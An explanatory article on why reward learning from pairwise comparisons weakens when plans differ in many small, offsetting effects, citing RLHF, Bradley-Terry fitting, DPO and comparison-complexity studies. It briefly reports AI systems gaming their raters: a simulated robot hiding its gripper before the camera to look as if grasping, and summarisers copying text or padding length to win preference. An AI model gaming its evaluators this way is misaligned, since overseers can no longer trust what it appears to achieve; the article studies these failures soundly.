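# How pairwise preference feedback degrades when plans have sweeping, diffuse consequences

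## How reward learning from comparisons works

Pairwise preference feedback is a way of training AI systems on judgements of which of two outputs is better. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn raw language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions. Developers use it for qualities that most people recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact.

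Researchers developed the method on tasks so short that a person could watch everything that mattered. Developers now also use it on agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, and people ask those agents for plans that someone has to judge before anyone carries them out. Some plans have diffuse consequences, meaning many effects that are individually small or distant and spread over many people. Whoever judges such a plan will see few of these effects. How much that matters depends on the steps between the judgement and the finished system.

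### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the procedure in three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person, or a model standing in for one) says which is better. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which can score any answer. In the third stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters need not look at these answers, because the reward model scores them.

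A pairwise comparison records which option won but not by how much. Some developers also ask raters how much better the winner is. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, on which raters could mark one answer as far better or only slightly better. The developers still reduced each rating to a single bit, recording only which answer was preferred, before fitting the reward model.

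So the size of the gap between two options has to come from somewhere else, and it comes from an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict how often the stronger player wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

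Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss and then adjust the reward model to bring the average loss down:

loss = −log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

Suppose the current scores put A ahead by 2. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is about seven times as large. Over many raters, these corrections balance out. When 88 out of 100 people pick A, the average loss is lowest with A ahead by about 2. When all 100 pick A, the formula sets no upper limit on the lead. The reward model therefore learns how much better A is from how often people pick B.

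The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. Lambert points out that the data has the same limit, because a rater will still prefer one answer to a prompt even when all of them are wrong.

The scores come from a neural network called the reward model. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on the method, shows the common design, which is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the text. The reward model can score texts that raters never compared by extrapolating from the ones they did, but the extrapolation can be wrong. The last stage of training therefore normally includes a penalty. The algorithm maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the language model being trained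 has drifted from its starting point, where β is a number the developers choose. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift far and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, at the optimum of this penalised objective, an option's score equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. The ratio is the probability the trained model gives the option divided by the probability the starting model gave it. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This saves a good deal of computing but keeps the same assumptions about how raters choose.

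Comparisons are still in everyday use. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA language model, a large language model acts as the rater during training and compares every pair of answers to each prompt. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), generative reward models like this generalize better to unfamiliar material than traditional Bradley-Terry models, though the generative models' training data still includes human preferences.

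Developers have also applied the method to agents. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a model that plans an open-ended investigation, gathers evidence and writes a report. Its developers cut finished trajectories (records of an agent's messages, its actions and the responses to them) at pivotal decision points. Each training example contains the trajectory up to the cut, plus one chosen and one rejected continuation.

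### A backflip in 900 comparisons

Learning from human comparisons is an older idea, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show that it could work with modern neural networks and a practical amount of human feedback. The team, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Raters could pick either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. The team fitted several reward models, each to a different sample of the answers, and sent raters the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising against the current reward models.

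The researchers tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as an agent that could see the score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

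In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which no scoring formula existed. The researchers themselves compared clips of the robot, and after about 900 comparisons it could repeatedly flip and land upright. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but that formula produced a much less elegant flip.

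This case is close to ideal for the method because the raters knew exactly what they wanted, and everything they cared about happened on the screen within two seconds.

One reason to ask raters to compare clips instead of scoring each one is that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, as Christiano and colleagues found. In their robotics tasks, the size of the rewards varied so much that raw scores were hard to predict, and a reward model trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained on scores. Neither kind consistently won in the Atari games. Lambert treats it as one of the core intuitions behind the method that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For example, a rater who could never program a backflip can still recognise one.

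All of this applies to options that a person can take in at a glance. The researchers even chose the clip length with this in mind. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, while very short ones were hard for raters to follow. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which raters no longer lost time getting their bearings, but no such length exists for a three-year plan.

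Problems first appeared when the method moved from robots to text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation task that took 60,000 human labels. The researchers had asked only for accuracy, raters preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the models learned to copy. In OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. In both cases the training worked, but the models learned to produce what raters chose, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

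### Two plans for a hospital network

Suppose a regional hospital network asks an AI agent how to cut its costs, and the agent offers two three-year plans. Plan A moves all laboratory work to one site and all purchasing to one national supplier. Plan B keeps the laboratories and local suppliers, but merges back offices and closes some outpatient clinics two days a week. Each plan opens with a table of savings, $40 million for A and $36 million for B.

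The savings are easy to see. The rest is a long tail of small effects. Under Plan A, blood results reach the outlying hospitals an hour later, night staff in three laboratories lose their shifts, and a laundry in a neighbouring town loses its largest customer. Under Plan B some patients drive further for a check-up and a few stop going. There are dozens more on either side, falling on patients, staff, suppliers and nearby towns. None of them would settle the matter alone, but together they could easily outweigh four million dollars. The rater reads both plans and picks one. (Both might be worse than leaving the network as it is, and the comparison would not reveal that either.)

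Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is useful here only if the rater meets four conditions.

Learning a reward from comparisons requires raters to have stable preferences to report. The idea that one number can represent what somebody wants goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which applies to people whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert concludes that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, whose preferences drift while they work and shift with the framing of the question. The basic formula also treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences, although, as Liu and colleagues note, they differ in expertise, attention and values. A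 rater who has never had to weigh slower blood tests against a laundry's survival may have no settled view on the hospital plans, and may form one on the spot from whatever the page emphasises.

The rater also has to see what matters. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They also removed the standard robotics tasks' penalty for using too much force at the joints, because a person watching a video cannot see force. Even so, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI reports that the team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth. With the hospital plans, nobody can remove the unseen effects from the goal or show them in the picture, because most of the plans' effects will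 happen after the choice, to people the rater never meets.

Reward learning also assumes that a rater's chance of making a mistake depends only on the difference in value between the two options. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater often picks the worse of two nearly equal options but almost never the worse of two very unequal ones. Real people also make random mistakes, however obvious the answer, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. That correction doesn't account for questions that are hard to think about. Two hospital plans that differ in forty ways may baffle raters even when one is far better, and the raters' split votes will then give the plans nearly equal scores.

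Finally, the rater's choice has to reflect the whole option. In the 2017 experiments, a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments, so every moment counted. For text, a reward model has to reduce all qualities to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the standard limitations of the Bradley-Terry approach. Raters may also have weighed those qualities unevenly. Lambert mentions a common bias in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the choice. If a rater compares one number from each plan's savings table and skims the rest, the label is still recorded as a judgement of the two complete plans.

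Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. Suppose Plan B is better once every small effect is counted, but 88 out of 100 raters choose Plan A because of its savings table. The fitted score for A is then about 2 higher than the score for B. With 10,000 raters, about 8,800 would choose A, the statistical uncertainty would shrink to a tenth, and individual slips would average out almost completely. Plan A would still be ahead by about 2, and the last stage of training would teach the agent to write more plans like it.

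## Why plans that differ in many effects are harder to compare

Suppose the hospital network finds a rater who can see every effect of both plans, knows how much each effect matters, and has no bias toward either plan. She still has to add up dozens of gains and losses in her head, so her total will be rough.

In the Bradley-Terry model, how often an evaluator errs depends only on the difference in value between the plans. But economists who study how people choose have found that two comparisons with the same value difference can have very different error rates, because one contains many more gains and losses that cancel out.

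### Dividing the value difference by the dissimilarity

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) presents a theory of this effect and illustrates it with phone plans. One plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. A rival costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte. Anyone who uses much data can see that the rival is cheaper, and a customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month would save $11.95. Another rival, at $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte, would save the same customer $13.15. This larger saving is harder to see because the customer has to weigh $21.05 in extra fixed fees against $34.20 saved on data.

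The theory captures this with a ratio:

ratio = |U(A) − U(B)| / d(A, B)

U(A) is the total value of option A, which is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight for how much it matters. The top of the ratio is therefore the value difference. The bottom is the dissimilarity, which adds up the sizes of all the differences, whichever option each one favours:

d(A, B) = Σ |w_k (A_k − B_k)|

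Here A_k and B_k are the two options' levels of attribute k, such as the monthly fee, and w_k is its weight. For the 12-gigabyte customer, the easy phone comparison has a ratio of 11.95 / 12.05, or 0.99. The hard one has a ratio of 13.15 / 55.25, or 0.24.

The ratio always lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 when one option is at least as good on every attribute, so that there is nothing to trade off. Economists call this dominance, and in the theory it makes a comparison as easy as it can be. The other guiding principle is similarity. If two pairs of options have the same value difference, the pair whose attributes are more alike is easier to compare, because the rater can ignore whatever the options share. (In everyday speech "similar" options are hard to choose between, but that usually means that they are about equally good, which is a matter of the top of the ratio.)

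Two options are also easier to compare when some of their advantages and disadvantages have already been added together. In an example from Shubatt and Yang with three equally important attributes, one option scores 10, 7 and 9 and the other scores 3, 15 and 5. The differences are +7, −8 and +4, so the net advantage is 3, the dissimilarity is 19 and the ratio of the two is 0.16. If the first option instead scores 3, 14 and 9, its total is still 26, but the differences are 0, −1 and +4, and the ratio rises to 0.6.

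To get from the ratio to a choice, the theory treats a rater's thinking as a noisy signal. The signal is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, plus a random error whose standard deviation is 1/√τ. The rater picks A if the result is positive. The quantity τ measures how easy the comparison is, and it rises with the ratio. The chance of a correct choice is then

P(correct) = Φ(√τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the familiar bell curve added up from the left. With √τ at 0 the rater is guessing and is right 50% of the time. At 1 she is right 84% of the time, and at 2 she is right 98% of the time. The signal is only about which option is better. A rater can be certain of that and have no idea by how much.

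### Tests on phone plans, lotteries and number sequences

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on three sets of choices between two options. In one set, people chose between phone plans with two to four attributes. The experimenters had set the value of each plan, so they knew which answer was right. Across 662 problems, the fitted error rate fell from 32% when the ratio was close to 0 to 6% when it was 1. People also took about 40% less time when the ratio was 1 than when it was close to 0, and felt surer of their answers.

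Adding the value difference in dollars to this calculation did not change the slope. Contrary to what the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the value difference had no measurable effect beyond its part in the ratio.

The other two datasets concern lotteries and payments at different dates. In these, the researchers could not know for certain what each person preferred, so they relied mainly on whether people contradicted themselves when they saw the same problem again. With the delayed payments, people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time at the highest ratios and about four times as often at the lowest. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for estimated value differences.

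They used a neural network, combined with existing theories, to estimate how much of the variation between problems was predictable. Their theory captured 70% of that predictable variation for phone plans and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments. Much of the variation for phone plans was unpredictable, so the theory explained only 36% of the total there. That is about as much as the best rival theory, in which people give a difference less weight when the attribute varies widely. Other ways of measuring dissimilarity fit the phone-plan choices about equally well, though they wrongly predict that people will sometimes do worse when one option dominates. The evidence for dividing by some measure of dissimilarity is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

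In an earlier study of lotteries, *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) looked for features of a choice that cause mistakes, without deciding beforehand which features to look for. They showed 1,148 people pairs of lotteries (and occasionally larger sets), asked which would pay more on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times, and offered $10 for a correct answer. Because the question was about average payout, the correct answer could be calculated. On average, people got 27% of the problems wrong.

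Out of 46 candidate features, the best predictor of errors was "excess dissimilarity", the dissimilarity of the two lotteries minus the difference in their average payouts. An 80% chance of $20, for example, is fairly easy to compare with a 70% chance of $21 and much harder to compare with a 21% chance of $70, although those two alternatives have the same average payout. Excess dissimilarity alone accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as the closeness of the average payouts did.

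Enke and Shubatt then combined this feature with a few weaker ones into an index of complexity and applied it to almost a million ordinary lottery choices, most of them from other researchers' earlier study. The share of people choosing the lottery with the higher average payout was 39 percentage points lower on the most complex problems than on the simplest. In two problems they picked by hand, the better option is worth about $7 more. 9% of people took the worse option when choosing between a sure $25 and a lottery that almost always pays $18, compared with 43% when both options were lotteries with a good chance of a loss.

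Lotteries may be a special case, and people may simply dislike some of them. Mezzadri and Woodford, in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, used a task that didn't involve preferences. They showed 112 participants at Columbia University two sequences of seven numbers, one number from each at a time, and paid them for saying which sequence had the higher average. In some trials each number appeared beside one of similar size, and in others the same two sets of numbers appeared with the pairing shifted.

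A shorter example shows why that might matter. Suppose the left-hand numbers are 15, 45 and 80, which total 140, and the right-hand numbers are 18, 47 and 79, which total 144. Paired in that order, their differences are 3, 2 and −1, and the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. If 15 is instead paired with 47, 45 with 79 and 80 with 18, the differences are 32, 34 and −62. The totals are the same, but the ratio falls to 4/128, or 0.03.

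Participants were right 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close and 52–53% of the time when they were not, which is barely better than chance. If they had first worked out a value for each sequence and then compared the two values, the pairing would not have mattered, so they must have compared the numbers pair by pair and added up the results. Each pair was on screen for less than a second, and a rater with an hour would surely do better, but participants who saw each pair for 0.9 seconds did no better than those who saw it for half a second.

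### Four effects and forty

Suppose that every effect on which the two hospital plans differ counts equally, as one unit, and that Plan B is better by two units. In a simple version of the choice, the plans differ in four effects, three favouring B and one favouring A. In a more realistic version, they differ in forty, with 21 favouring B and 19 favouring A. The value difference is 2 in each version, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts for both that 88% of raters will choose B.

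However, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The effect on accuracy depends on how steeply τ rises with the ratio. For illustration, let √τ equal 2.35 times the ratio, so that the theory matches Bradley-Terry on the simple version.

| | 4 differences | 40 differences |
|---|---|---|
| Effects favouring B and A | 3 and 1 | 21 and 19 |
| Value difference | 2 | 2 |
| Dissimilarity | 4 | 40 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.05 |
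| Raters choosing B, Bradley-Terry | 88% | 88% |
| Raters choosing B, ratio theory | 88% | 55% |
| Score difference fitted to those choices | 2 | 0.19 |
| Labels for a 95% reliable majority | 3 | about 300 |

The last row gives the number of independent raters needed for their majority vote to be right 95% of the time. If each rater is right 88% of the time, three are enough, and their majority is right 96% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, a single vote is little better than a coin toss, and it takes about 300 raters. Judging one pair of plans would then take a third as many comparisons as Christiano and colleagues needed to teach a robot a backflip.

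A reward model can combine labels from different plans with similar effects, so it does not need 300 labels for every pair. If slower blood tests appear in a hundred comparisons, the model's estimate of how raters value them can gradually improve. But each label provides much less information than it would if the plans differed in only four ways, so training requires more labels to compensate.

The slope of 2.35 is probably too steep. If we use the line fitted to the phone-plan errors instead, accuracy is 81% at a ratio of 0.5 and 69% at 0.05. A majority vote would then need about 5 labels in the simple version and 17 in the realistic one to be 95% reliable, which is manageable. But the line cannot hold near a ratio of 0. It predicts 68% accuracy at 0, where the options are equally good and raters can only split evenly. Accuracy must therefore drop to 50% somewhere close to 0, and plans with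 dozens of offsetting effects lie in that region. Neither estimate comes from an experiment with forty attributes, so accuracy for hospital plans could be anywhere between 55% and 69%, or outside that range.

The example also fixed the value difference at 2. Plans that differ in more effects typically differ more in value, but this difference grows more slowly than the dissimilarity. Suppose each effect is equally likely to favour either plan, independently of the others. The gains and losses then mostly cancel, and the typical value difference is about 0.8 × √n, where n is the number of effects. The dissimilarity grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity falls roughly as 1/√n.

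With 40 random effects, the typical value difference is about 5 and the ratio is about 0.13. With 400 effects, the difference is about 16 and the ratio is 0.04. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the comparison gets easier, with 99% of raters choosing the better plan at 40 effects and nearly all of them at 400. The ratio theory, with the illustrative slope, predicts that it gets harder, with 62% choosing the better plan at 40 effects and 54% at 400. Under the ratio theory, the number of labels needed for a reliable majority rises from about 50 to about 480, so ten times as many effects require about ten times as many labels.

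But when 60% of the effects favour Plan B, the ratio settles at 0.2 as the list grows, and accuracy stays at about 68%. So a comparison is hard when many effects favour each plan, not simply because the consequences are sweeping. This is usually the case when both plans come from a competent planner who has already discarded the options that are worse in every respect.

### When a hard choice looks like a close one

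In Shubatt and Yang's theory, choices between two options are noisy but unbiased. If one option is better, each rater is more likely to pick it, however hard the comparison. This helps preference feedback, because with enough raters the majority will be right about any pair of plans.

In some problems in Enke and Shubatt's arithmetic task, people judged a lottery against a sure payment. The lottery's complexity had no overall effect on how often they picked it. They picked more complex lotteries less often when the lottery was the right answer and more often when it was the wrong one. This is good evidence that complexity made people guess more rather than putting them off, since an aversion to complexity would have made them pick complex lotteries less often overall.

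When developers fit a reward model to these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55–45 split can only mean that the two options are almost equally good. The model therefore gives Plan B a lead of 0.19 instead of 2, and more labels only make the estimate of 0.19 more precise. Shubatt and Yang warn that when noise varies from one comparison to another, inferring how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it can be misleading.

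The size of the lead matters in the last stage of training. A result derived by Rafailov and colleagues implies that training ideally multiplies the odds of the agent producing one option over another by exp(score difference / β), where β again sets the strength of the drift penalty. With β set to 1, a lead of 2 multiplies the odds of the agent writing Plan B rather than Plan A by about seven. A lead of 0.19 raises those odds by only about a fifth, so the agent would learn the right lesson about the hospital, but very weakly.

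It gets worse when there are other, easier lessons to learn. Imagine a Plan C, identical to Plan A except for one plain improvement worth one unit, such as free parking for patients. Plan C is better than A by 1, and B is better than A by 2, so B is the best of the three. Now ask a great many raters about each pair, again with the illustrative slope:

- C against A: the plans differ in one way, the ratio is 1, and 99% choose C.
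- B against A: 55% choose B.
- B against C: the plans differ in 41 ways, and 52% choose B.

The majority is right on every pair. But when each pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total share of wins, and C has far more wins than B because it beats A so often. The fitted scores put C about 0.6 ahead of B, and adding more labels would not change the order. A reward model trained on such data would score plans with one visible improvement higher than plans with a larger advantage spread thinly over many effects, even though no rater had that bias.

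Economists have run into the same problem with real data. The standard formula for analysing lottery choices is the Bradley-Terry formula with lotteries' values in place of scores. Enke and Shubatt showed that it predicts too many mistakes on simple problems and too few on complex ones. It can also suggest preferences that people may not have. People appeared averse to risk when the researchers fitted the formula to problems in which the lottery was worth more than the sure payment, and mildly fond of risk when they fitted it to problems in which the lottery was worth less. People who were neutral about risk but made more mistakes with riskier lotteries would produce both results.

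Enke and Shubatt addressed this by adding one number to the formula, which lets the amount of noise rise with the complexity of the problem. A model that assumes people just want the highest average payout explained 46% of the variation in choices without this number and 60% with it. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, explained slightly less than 60% without the added number.

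Reward models could in principle include a similar correction, so that a split vote on a complicated pair would count as weaker evidence that the plans are equal. But developers can't tell from the votes alone whether raters split because the plans were about equally good or because they were hard to compare, so they would need a separate measure of difficulty. For lotteries, a computer can calculate one from the payouts and probabilities. Two three-year plans written in prose don't come with such numbers, and producing them would mean identifying and weighing the plans' effects, which is most of the work the rater was supposed to do.

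Raters' own uncertainty might be a clue that is easier to get. In Enke and Shubatt's experiments, people's stated uncertainty about their choices followed the complexity of the problem and had almost nothing to do with how close the options were in value. If the same is true of plans, a rater who says she is lost gives information that her vote doesn't. Christiano and colleagues excluded their raters' "can't tell" answers from the data used to fit the reward model.

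Asking raters to put a value on each plan instead would turn the noise into bias. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, people who find an option hard to compare with a list of prices tend to place it near the middle of the list. They confirmed this with lotteries that most people rejected in a direct choice but valued more highly in dollars than the alternative. The contradiction disappeared when people valued the same lotteries in terms of chances to win a fixed prize. The theory predicts unbiased noise in direct choices only when two options are considered on their own. If a third plan is in view, a rater who can't judge Plan A at all, but can see that Plan B is better than the third, has a reason to favor B and may choose it even if A is better.

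### From phone plans to hospital plans

The main reason to expect the same pattern with plans is that it has appeared in very different tasks. Phone tariffs, lotteries, delayed payments and rows of numbers have little in common except that people had to add up advantages and disadvantages, as a rater comparing two plans also must. The effect is therefore probably in the same direction for plans, but its size is much less certain.

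The participants in these experiments had all the information they needed on the screen, in numbers, and in the phone-plan and number tasks they also knew how much each number counted. A rater comparing real plans has to decide, for example, how many minutes of delay to a blood test are worth one night-shift job. Shubatt and Yang suggest that uncertainty about such weights is one reason tradeoffs are hard. Their formula doesn't account for some attributes being harder to trade off than others, although they offer an extension that does. Uncertainty about weights should make accuracy with real plans lower than the experiments imply.

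The length of the list probably matters too. In the formula, a plan better in all forty respects is as easy to recognise as one better in both of two respects, because the ratio is 1 either way. But a person reading forty items may lose track or stop reading. Enke and Shubatt found that lotteries with more possible payouts caused more errors even after accounting for dissimilarity, though this effect was much weaker.

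However, raters can take their time, make notes or use a spreadsheet. Shubatt and Yang's theory treats the difficulty of a comparison as fixed and does not model people who work harder on harder questions. Good presentation may also help. If an analyst has already combined twelve effects on travel time into one figure, the rater faces fewer differences and a higher ratio. The ratio for a pair of plans therefore depends on how finely someone lists their effects. This makes it hard to calculate for hospital plans, which don't come with a list of attributes as phone plans do.

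The most serious doubt is whether the errors are unbiased. Mezzadri and Woodford fitted several models to each participant's answers. A version of Shubatt and Yang's theory reproduced the drop in accuracy well for about half of the participants. But for most people in both halves, the best description combined noise that varied with the pairing and a consistent distortion in how they weighed differences. Some gave large differences too much weight and others too little, and a few came close to ignoring size and just counting which side had won more often.

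Raters who count effects will all prefer a plan with 21 small benefits to one with 19 large ones, so their errors do not average out. In the number task, the two tendencies had opposite effects and the experimenters made the correct answer equally likely to be on either side, but nobody balances real plans that way.

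## How raters choose between complex options, and whether the preferred plan works better

A rater who can't add up forty effects still has to pick a plan. Some raters stop reading early or judge by something easy to see, such as length. Others form a preference as they read, or answer without having one. The resulting labels look the same in the data as careful judgements.

How much harm this does depends on whether the shortcuts scatter raters' choices or push most of them the same way.

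### What raters read and what they skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how raters read before they choose. They blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. In their dataset, PreferRead, 300 people each compared ten pairs of chatbot answers, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

Raters seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. In 54% of trials they went back to a text they had already left, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Rereading a favourite may help a rater find its faults, but the rater will still miss any merit in the skipped part of the other answer.

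Stopping early is often sensible, since one bad paragraph can be enough to decide between two texts. Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed, but this doesn't show that the ending was unimportant, because two people who both skip it can easily agree about the beginning. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The texts were also short, averaging 356 words for a prompt and its two answers, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the material. Uncovering words with a mouse is slow and may have encouraged skipping, but long documents encourage it too. In the hospital plans, the savings table comes first and the many small effects come later, where readers are most likely to skip.

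### Preferences formed on the spot

Even a rater who reads every word may have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because people give them without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

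In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference feedback contains plenty of both. They searched two datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once, on scales up to 100. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

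The researchers treat the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference. They found 44 instances in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They relied on their own judgement and looked only at inconsistent scores, so these percentages don't measure how common either problem is.

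In the other dataset, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

Two of these pairs show the difference between noise and bias. Both requests in one pair asked how to find security flaws in an app. About 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor requests, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65 because the change of wording pushed people in the same direction. Ten times as many raters would probably have made both averages very precise but left them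 different, even though the two requests really asked the same question.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in simulated panels of five raters, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This figure may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the more consistent half of the raters votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. Those 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the figure was calculated this way, removing the inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts.

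Removing inconsistent raters can flip a verdict without making it more accurate. The researchers call a rater inconsistent if that person's scores vary a lot among requests on the same theme, compared with the person's scores overall. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could meet that definition. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. But these raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, so removing them predictably raises the average harm score.

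These people gave scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than giving scores. They think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they expect problems with questions that are unfamiliar or depend on values. Weighing slower blood tests against the survival of a laundry is unfamiliar and also depends on values.

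Raters can disagree even when their preferences are clear and stable. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in over 30% of the pairs in two datasets. Over 75% of these disagreements involved matters on which reasonable people can differ, such as length, complexity or how to interpret an ambiguous prompt.

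Reward models tend to predict a clear winner even when raters don't agree on one. When most raters had called a pair a tie, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, still gave the option it scored higher a 76% chance of being preferred, on average. When raters agreed on a winner, the figure was only slightly higher, at 84%.

AI raters don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changed the choices of several open-weight models. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but among Gemma 3 models, the 27-billion-parameter version was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion one. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering didn't consistently reduce their sensitivity. These are small models by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

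### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People often value an outcome about the same regardless of how many it affects, a well-known bias that matters especially when consequences are diffuse. Economists sometimes put a price on things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes, by asking people what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) asked shopping-mall visitors what they would pay to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds would die, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so they barely changed even when the number of birds was a hundred times larger.

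Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected the government to use such surveys to calculate damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in 2010 that Exxon had not influenced the team's questions or methods, although the team knew the results might be used in court.

Critics blamed the questionnaires. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, accepted that surveys can produce this result but argued that good design usually avoids it, citing more than 30 tests on independent groups. People may also have good reasons to ignore the number. They may doubt that the programme would work, or think in different units from the researcher. Someone who cares whether a species survives might see little difference between losing 2,000 birds and losing 200,000 out of many millions.

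Carson also re-examined an earlier claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they would pay 50% more, a larger difference than "only slightly" suggests. Carson also points out that economic theory requires only that people not pay less for more, with no rule for how much larger the payment should be.

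For preference feedback, though, raters need to judge the size of an effect as well as its direction. Suppose Plan A delays blood results by an hour for 20,000 patients a year, and Plan B makes 900 people drive further for a check-up. To compare them, a rater has to multiply a small harm by a large number of people. If the rater would be about as concerned by 200 delayed results as by 20,000, they may give the delay as little as a hundredth of the weight it should have. This underestimate grows with the number of people who share the harm.

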